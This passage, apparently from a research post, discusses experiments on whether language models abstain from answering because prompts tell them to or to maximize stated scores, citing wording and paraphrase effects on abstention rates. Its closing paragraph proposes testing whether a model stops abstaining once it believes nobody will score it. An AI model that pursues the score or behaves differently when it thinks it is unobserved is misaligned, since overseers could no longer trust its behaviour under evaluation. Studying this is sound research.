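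The most direct test would give the model an instruction that conflicts with the stated penalty. A prompt could tell the model to abstain below 50% confidence but also announce a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, which calls for a threshold of 90%. If the model were 70% confident, it would answer if it was following the instruction and abstain if it was maximizing its score. None of the experiments above included this test.

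Another test is to state the same payoffs in different words. A model that responds to the payoffs should abstain equally often under each wording. In Moon's experiment, the 12 models abstained on 20% of questions under the original rubric at a threshold of 0.75, on 24% when the same rule appeared as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. They abstained on 55% when the prompt permitted abstention but gave no threshold. The models clearly reacted much more to the wording than to the stakes. GPT-5 mini behaved almost identically when Zong and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number. A rational adviser would do the same, but so would a model that mostly ignored the amounts.

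A model's sensible response to the threshold can depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained one small model on rubrics with four different thresholds, and it then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. When Moon added a request to keep the reply short, the model answered 93%. The request did not change the payoffs, so a model that was weighing them would have had no reason to stop abstaining.

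The evidence suggests that small open models respond to a prompt's instructions and wording rather than to the stated stakes. I think the question is still open for frontier models, because they tend to abstain more often when the stated threshold is higher, and no one has published the tests that would explain why.

A further test would vary whether the model expects anyone to score its answers. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with invented documents about what a grader rewards. If a model stopped abstaining once it believed that nobody would score its answers, it must have been pursuing the score, whereas if it kept abstaining, it was following the rubric as an instruction.
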